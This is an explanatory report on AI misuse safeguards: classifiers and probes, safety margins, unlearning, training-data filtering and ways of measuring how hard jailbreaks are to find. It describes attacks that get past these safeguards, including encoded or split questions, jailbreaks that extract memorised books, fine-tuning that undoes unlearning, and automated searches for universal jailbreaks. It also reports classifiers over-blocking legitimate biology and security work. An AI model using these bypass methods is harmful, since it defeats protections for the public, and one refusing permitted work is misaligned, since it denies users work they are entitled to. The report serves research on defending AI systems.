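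When a model is asked to infer something about a person, the failures of different layers may be almost perfectly correlated. A stalker and a tourist can send the same question with the same picture, and the model's activations and answer may then be identical too, so extra layers that examine them can't tell the two users apart. Access control and log review could help if the company knew something about the user or saw a pattern of similar requests, but a stalker may ask only once.

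### How written rules become a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes Anthropic's approach to training classifiers. The approach starts with a constitution, meaning a list of written rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

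The researchers used a model without refusal training to write requests covering all the categories in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. They translated and paraphrased these examples, disguised some with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model generate further attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors so the classifiers would learn what to allow. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. To cover a new danger, they could change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

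After each new token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. An encoded answer could fool this classifier, but the user normally has to set up the encoding first, so the researchers trained the request classifier to block such attempts. This makes the two classifiers less likely to fail together, because a trick that gets past one tends to trigger the other.

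To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. A layer can still fail when its classifier makes the right decision. One report seemed to succeed, but the attacker had benefited from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

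The prototype blocked too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts kept out of its training. With the classifiers, Claude refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

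The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, so they don't show that one system was both as robust as the prototype and as convenient as the later, practical version. Anthropic later reported that this version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. It also reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had uncovered one universal jailbreak of its first-generation classifiers.

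### A cheaper second generation

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could hide a question by splitting it into pieces, as in the chemical example, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, so it could miss the connection between question and answer. The researchers replaced these classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then checks each part of the answer against it.

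A "high-risk vulnerability" was a technique that got more than five of eight forbidden weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. People attacking the old design found 13 in 695,000 attempts. Those attacking the exchange classifier found two in 226,000, a little under half the rate. But the exchange classifier added 50% more computation than the old design did.

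The next version saved money by screening in two stages. A small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger, more accurate one. Flagged exchanges got a second check instead of an immediate refusal, so the first stage could flag some harmless requests without annoying many users.

The final version uses the linear probe as its first stage. The probe adds very little computation because it reuses numbers the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

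| System | Added computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear. Anthropic says the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

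The improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the old design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average. But even at that rate, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, if the attempts were independent. The comparison with the exchange classifier is even weaker evidence of improvement, since at its rate they would have found fewer than two.

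The size of the drop in false positives depends on the baseline. The final system flagged 0.05% of real requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation, using the 0.38-percentage-point figure from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of requests, and compared with that the drop was about a third. The final system refused slightly more requests than the two versions before it.

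Even a low block rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a system blocks 0.05% of all requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 500, but only ten of the million would be dangerous. Even if the system caught all ten, 98% of its blocks would be false positives.

Nobody in these tests found a universal jailbreak of the final system. Experts working outside the bug bounty found some for the two-stage version without the probe, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI reported that automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against two of the best-defended systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's request classifier for GPT-5.

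### The safety margin and its price

A developer can also make a classifier harder to get past by having it block more. The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A low threshold creates a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

Suppose the scores run from 0 for clearly safe to 100 for clearly dangerous, and every dangerous request scores at least 70. An attacker has a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points. If the threshold is 70, a dangerous request that would have scored 80 now scores 60 and gets through. If the threshold is 40, the classifier still blocks it, and the only requests the disguise gets through are ones that would have scored between 40 and 60, none of which are dangerous. A disguise that lowered scores by 60 points would get the same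 dangerous request past both thresholds.

The margin also blocks every legitimate request that scores between 40 and 70. Anthropic accepted many such blocks when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a much larger margin for cybersecurity than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifier should do |
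|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code that exploits a flaw, testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

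The high-risk category includes much of the daily work of security professionals. A professional and a criminal may ask for the same code, and the classifier can't tell who is asking or whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic plans to keep blocking these requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. Its verification programmes for security and life-science organisations partly address the problem by letting vetted users get models with looser safeguards.

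At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, because one session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

The wider margin and the other safeguards made the model hard to jailbreak. Outsiders found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing before launch, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. In July, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of common jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak for either. They did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can work better against strong defences.

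Fixing a known weakness can make jailbreaks harder still. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to that one technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different one.

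Anthropic at first blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough for a model that could help well-resourced attackers with real laboratory research. Harmful and beneficial work can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

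In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In the company's tests, biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers and drug developers could not rely on Fable 5.

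Raising the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through. Retraining the classifier to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones can avoid some of this loss. Anthropic says the new classifier does distinguish them better and still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. The announcement doesn't include a figure for missed harmful requests to compare with the 85%, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

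Anthropic adjusts the margin as its models become more capable. It kept a wide cyber margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because that model was better at cyber tasks. Fable 5.1's classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. When Opus 5.5 became better at biology than Opus 5, Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

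Anthropic puts identifying people from public sources in the low-risk category, and these requests fall partly within the cyber classifier's margin. Fable 5 may therefore block some of them, but stopping them isn't the classifier's main purpose. Handing them to a weaker model would also protect people less than it does in biology, because weaker models can often identify the person too.

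## Removing information from a model instead of suppressing it

The safeguards described so far leave the information in the model, so anyone who gets past them can extract it. A developer could instead make the model unable to answer. One method is unlearning, which is further training meant to erase information from a finished model. The other is to filter the unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

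### Memorised books

Copyrighted books are the clearest example of how much a model can retain while refusing to reproduce it. A model that recites several thousand words of a novel in order must have stored them, because it could not guess them. Developers train their models not to recite books this way and add filters to catch long quotations.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced text without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a simple, public jailbreak. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel and the cost of the same attempt on *Frankenstein*, *The Hobbit* and *A Game of Thrones*. The costs exclude the search for a working jailbreak.

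| Model | Share of Harry Potter recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost | Cost of each of the other three books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | $55 to $135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | $0.36 to $0.52 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | $23 to $77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | $0.16 to $0.19 |

The attempt on GPT-4.1 was cheap because it ended when the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so a low cost does not always mean that a book was easy to extract. The researchers also used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. Most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude reproduced four books almost completely.

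GPT-4.1's refusal was poor evidence of what it had stored. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. They also tried a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in any of the four models' training data, and none of the models could continue it.

Further training can bring out the same material without a jailbreak. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into full passages, then gave them summaries of books by other authors. Before this training, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced about half of a book on average, and as much as 85% to 90% of some.

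These percentages count any run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. About three quarters of the matching text came in runs of fewer than ten words, but some of the books were reproduced in long stretches. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

Training on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the models were recalling the books and not just learning a new skill. Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The version without instruction training reproduced a lot of text from the books, and the instruction-trained version reproduced almost none. Further training of the instruction-trained version on Murakami brought most of the text back.

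### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Some train the model to make larger errors on the unwanted text. Another, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads about a forbidden subject. Developers usually train the model on ordinary text at the same time so it keeps its other abilities. Afterwards, the model may do little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology, but a low score doesn't show whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

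Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. A method has removed that answer only if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would have been no different had the answer been 1949 (apart from random variation in training). In symbols,

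*I(U(θ); Y) = 0*

where *θ* is the weights after the original training, *U(θ)* is the weights after unlearning, and *Y* is the answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, nobody can use the weights to do better than guessing.

Mutual information is hard to measure directly, so the researchers devised a test. They took facts that a model had supposedly unlearned, such as the years of historical events, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and asked it about the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model did much better than chance, it must have kept the knowledge.

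The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. After retraining on 628 facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 80%, an unlearned model that scored 70% would have a recovery rate of 88%, but one that only guessed would still have a rate of 31%. Retraining also restored knowledge in a model whose developers had tried to make it resistant to retraining.

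Retraining a model on a handful of unrelated examples can be enough to restore information that unlearning was meant to remove. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods with refusal training on the same small model. Without any protection, the model answered 64.4% of questions on hazardous biology correctly.

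| Protection | Score with protection in place | After training on 10 unrelated examples | After switching off components inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, and NPO was somewhat harder. The method in the last column uses the same idea as the work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, and it recovered RMU's missing knowledge without retraining. RMU did have one advantage over refusal training, which was that the researchers could read few correct answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers but many from those of the refusal-trained model.

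All of these attacks need access to the weights or a way to train the model, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. Users of a closed chatbot normally have neither, so unlearning could still make it harder to jailbreak, even if the knowledge remains in the model. However, some companies sell further training as a service, which is how Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes current unlearning methods as lacking robustness and the underlying mechanism as poorly understood. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the request, the model's internal activity or its reasoning. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these methods may suppress an answer without removing the information behind it.

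*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a new method. The strongest attack in the comparison retrained models on a mixture of forgotten and ordinary material, and the new method let the least knowledge return. Its lead was less consistent against weaker attacks. The test used TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn facts about invented authors and then must forget them. Deeb and Roger found that such tests can be too easy. When their model had learned the birthdays of invented people in a late round of training, two of the three unlearning methods held up well against retraining, but the same methods failed on knowledge from the original training.

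### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is more promising because the model never learns the unwanted material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without most of the text about dangerous biology.

Checking every document with an AI model would have taken a lot of computing, so the researchers first searched for technical terms related to the subject. The strictest version of the filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

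The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. When they had to assess each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to teach the models what they had missed by training them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by earlier methods, which attackers can typically undo within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

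The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing costs would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text could be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used contains only a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, yet its developers spent more than $200,000 on it and its test questions.

Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models used it to answer well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model kept it from doing so, but no model withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. This weakness may matter less for weapons, because someone who can find the right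 document may not need much help from the model.

Filtering might work even better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, partly because models can learn from short fragments of text. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

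The largest model trained on filtered data, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The gap was smaller for smaller models. The filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than usual on biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. Bringing it back to the level of an unfiltered model took 13 times as much medical text as doing the same for a model treated with RMU.

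Filters inevitably miss some documents on an unwanted subject. To limit what a model retains from them, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved part of the model for that subject. During training, text labelled as belonging to the subject changed only the reserved part. Much of what the model learned from unlabelled text on the subject was also stored there, and the researchers deleted that part after training.

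The researchers used this method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after RMU. A strict filter matched the 92 million only by also discarding medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method preserved more of these related subjects for the same loss of biology, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

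None of the models in these filtering experiments was close to a commercial chatbot in size or ability. Still, the evidence for filtering is much better than the evidence for unlearning. A developer may be able to train a model that contains so little of a well-defined body of dangerous knowledge that jailbreaking it would reveal little.

### Why an inference can't be deleted like a fact

Developers can also filter facts about people out of the training data, because a model can't recite someone's address from memory if it has never seen it. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers scrubbed sensitive personal information from all of the model's pretraining data.

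After a developer removes a person's address from a model, the model might still work it out from a photograph by combining clues in the picture with general knowledge about places. This could happen even if the photograph is new to the model and the training data never linked that person to that street. In that case there is no stored answer to delete, so the developer would have to remove the general knowledge the model used.

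GPT-4 inferred that one commuter was in Melbourne from a complaint about a hook turn. A developer could remove every mention of hook turns from the training data, but then the model couldn't explain the manoeuvre to a visiting driver. The developer would also have to remove tram routes and local football clubs, since the commuter might mention those too. Protecting residents would require a model that contained very little information about Melbourne, and people in other cities would need the same protection.

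Deeb and Roger limit their definition of removal to answers that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge, which excludes most sensitive inferences. Their test also doesn't work well for skills. It requires two sets of questions where learning the answers to one doesn't help with the other, and they note that such sets are hard to construct for a skill like coding. The same is true of working out where a photograph was taken. If a developer claimed to have removed this ability, retraining the model on some photographs might teach it to locate others.

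The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering is also more serious when a model is asked to infer things about people. An attacker who wants help with a weapon has to find a document with the missing information, but someone asking about a person already has the photograph or the posts and includes them in the prompt. If the model can search the web, it may find the remaining facts itself. Filtering out personal information would therefore do more to stop a model from identifying people from memory than to stop an agent from looking them up.

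O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. They contrast this with general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, which filtering has not reliably suppressed. The knowledge a model uses to infer things about people is rarely confined to a few documents. A model can learn how teachers complain about their work, or what houses look like in Portugal, from novels, news reports and holiday reviews.

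The medical experiment is the best evidence against this argument. Medicine is also a broad subject that involves reasoning from clues, and Rathi and Radford removed most of their model's ability in it. A developer could probably do something similar with geography, but the model would lose other useful abilities too. Medicine has a fairly clear boundary, and most of the model's other abilities survived without it. People rely on a model's knowledge of places and social habits when they plan a trip, translate a letter or ask about a news story, and few legitimate users would accept that loss.

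### Abilities that might be narrow enough to remove

The ability to match faces to names might be easier to remove. A model can name a stranger from a face alone only if it has stored a link between that face and that name, so this ability is closer to a collection of facts than to general reasoning. Describing a face or telling a blind user that someone is smiling doesn't require names. A developer could blur faces in the training pictures or delete names from their captions. Blurring might make the model worse at describing faces, but deleting names should have little effect beyond making public figures harder to recognise.

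The filtering experiments described above all used text-only models, so they give only indirect evidence about faces. The closest evidence comes from another test by Shilov and colleagues, who trained a tiny model on simple stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. Their method still worked when they left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, although the model's English declined slightly more than with ordinary filtering. A language is a much broader ability than matching faces to names, which suggests that breadth alone doesn't prevent removal. But Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, while the name of a person in a photograph might appear anywhere in the surrounding text.

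Even if this worked, it would mostly protect famous people, because few private people appear in enough captioned photographs for a model to learn their faces. Someone trying to identify a private person could give the model a second, named photograph and ask whether the two show the same person, which doesn't require the model to have stored a name. Removing the ability to compare faces would also stop people from using the model to sort their family photographs.

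Developers might be able to make location estimates less precise in a similar way. A model trained without photographs labelled with exact coordinates might still recognise a city but be worse at finding the street. That would help someone whose picture shows only a balcony and some rooftops, but it would help less if the picture included a street sign or the name of a local shop, which the model could still read.

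## Measuring how hard a jailbreak is to find

Developers can remove only some kinds of knowledge from a model, so they suppress most of what they want to withhold, and a jailbreak can recover it. How much protection suppression gives depends partly on how hard a jailbreak is to find. The attack success rate doesn't measure this, because a jailbreak that works on 90% of forbidden requests might have taken ten minutes or ten weeks to develop.

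Testers have measured how hard a jailbreak is to find by timing experts, estimating the cost of an automated search, and offering rewards to see whether anyone can claim them. These methods can give very different impressions of the same model.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbroken model's answers must be about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which rules out jailbreaks that make the model's answers too poor to be useful.

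The institute's best-known result compares two leading systems that came out six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks targeted biological misuse and worked about equally well. The expert only had to find and apply an already public weakness to jailbreak the earlier system, but needed a new technique for the later one.

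The comparison appears to rest on one search per system, and luck has a large effect on how long a search takes. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. If two systems were equally hard to jailbreak, the chance that the later one would take at least *r* times as long as the earlier one is

*P = 1 ÷ (1 + r)*

For *r* = 40, that is 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. The later system was therefore probably harder to jailbreak, but 40 is a very imprecise estimate of how much harder. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from just over 1 to more than 1,500. The fact that the expert had to invent something new is better evidence of progress than the ratio.

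The progress is also uneven. The institute has often found it much easier to jailbreak models on subjects other than biological misuse, and basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the smaller model monitoring it cannot. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

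In 2026 the institute's experts took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the fix worked.

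The six hours were for cyberattacks, and the seven from the year before were for biology, which developers defend most heavily. The slight drop therefore doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI did much more of its own searching. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. This account of the card's findings comes from a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which adds that the jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks and didn't appear to reduce the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill. According to the card, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific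 attacks.

As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no posts about the time needed to jailbreak newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network every time they completed a run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. But the testers had disabled the safeguards, so these figures measure the time and money the model needs to attack a network, not what a person needs to jailbreak the model.

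OpenAI reports that in its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra, a nearly fivefold drop. This is a large improvement against attacks OpenAI already has, but the tests don't measure how long an expert would need to come up with one OpenAI hasn't seen.

The number of hours experts take to find a jailbreak is easy to understand, and expert testers work much as a skilled attacker would, changing their approach in response to what the model does. But an outsider would probably need longer than testers who have the developer's help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave UK AISI's testers prototypes of its safeguards, let them see its monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so that they could examine others separately.

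Testers also get better with practice. A team that has jailbroken dozens of systems can start on the next one with ideas that worked before, so if its search takes as long as it did a year earlier, the safeguards have probably improved, even though the measured time is the same.

### The cost of an automated search

Experts are scarce, and no two work the same way, which makes it hard to compare many models fairly. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, tried to solve this problem with its AI Security Leaderboard. For the leaderboard, FAR.AI sends the same attacks to every model and estimates the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak.

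Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. An attack can combine several techniques, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to pass three rounds in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It first had to work on four of eight forbidden requests in the domain, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests (75%). Automated graders accepted an answer only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

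| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, an attacker choosing combinations at random would have to try about 16 on average before finding one that is universal in some domain, while one choosing from the expert's list would need one or two. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers are about 56 and two. The leaderboard bases its prices on the random attacks, so an experienced attacker would pay much less.

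Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 most technical questions without a jailbreak when the researchers asked each one up to ten times.

The researchers' cost formula has four terms:

*cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor*

The price per attempt is what the model's provider charges for processing one request and its answer. Suppose it is $0.02.

A candidate is one combination of techniques that might turn out to be a universal jailbreak. A sensible attacker doesn't test every candidate thoroughly. The formula assumes that the attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the survivors on up to 103 requests in all. With 103 requests, the attacker can tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and a 20% risk of rejecting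 the better one. If 5% of candidates survive the quick check, the average number of attempts per candidate is

*8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75*

The number of candidates an attacker must try depends on how common working jailbreaks are. To calculate it, the researchers estimate each candidate's chance of passing both tests, add up the chances, and divide the number of candidates by that sum. If 1,000 candidates have chances that add up to 20, the attacker will try about 50 before one passes.

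The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble one another. If ten equally good candidates work and have no distinguishing techniques in common, the factor is 1. If all ten are really the same attack, it is 10. Suppose it is 2, meaning that the successes represent only half as many separate ideas. The total is then

*$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50*

The redundancy factor is debatable. An attacker who tries these 1,000 candidates in random order will, on average, find a working one just as quickly whether or not the successes are similar, so that attacker would spend half as much, $12.75. The factor makes more sense as an allowance for the researchers' choice of candidates, because if every success depends on one idea, another team might have left that idea out and found nothing.

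Finding no working jailbreak among 1,000 candidates doesn't prove that none exists. If one in every 333 possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The researchers therefore assume that the candidates' chances of working add up to about 3, the highest total reasonably compatible with finding nothing. Using the observed total of zero would mean dividing by zero, which would make the expected number of attempts infinite. With a total of 3, an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average, or more if working jailbreaks are rarer.

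With the leaderboard's own data, this method gives a cost above $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain. The figure is a minimum, and it assumes that at least one of the combinations is a universal jailbreak. Because it is the same for both models, we can't use it to tell which is harder to jailbreak. Testing twice as many candidates without success would roughly double the figure, even though the models would be no safer.

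### Two prices for the same model

The leaderboard's documents contain two cost measures for the models that did fail. One is the average cost per universal jailbreak, which is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It is $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The other price, which comes from the formula, is an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak in one domain. Timm and colleagues calculated it for an attacker who begins with the quick check on eight requests and for one who runs the full test of 103 requests on every candidate.

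| Domain | Grok 4.5, quick check first | Grok 4.5, full test every time | Gemini 3.1 Pro, quick check first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

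Leaving out the quick check makes the search five to eleven times as expensive, so the cost depends heavily on how efficiently the attacker searches as well as on the model's safeguards. The ranking of the models is more reliable. When Timm and colleagues changed the settings of their formula one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two models always cost much more than both.

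*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, blurs these distinctions. It claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and most of those found by random search worked in only one. The researchers found no universal biology jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with the expert's attacks.

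The announcement also gives a price of $24 for cyber, which it calls Grok's weakest domain. The formula gives $206, the highest price among the four domains in which Grok failed. The two figures may differ because random search found many cyber jailbreaks that were variations on a few ideas. These would lower the average cost, but the redundancy factor would largely cancel their effect in the formula.

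Filters outside the models probably explain much of the biology results. When the researchers sent their biology requests without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked at least 97% of them before Gemini began to answer, and Grok's system blocked more than 80%. Neither system blocked any cyber requests this way.

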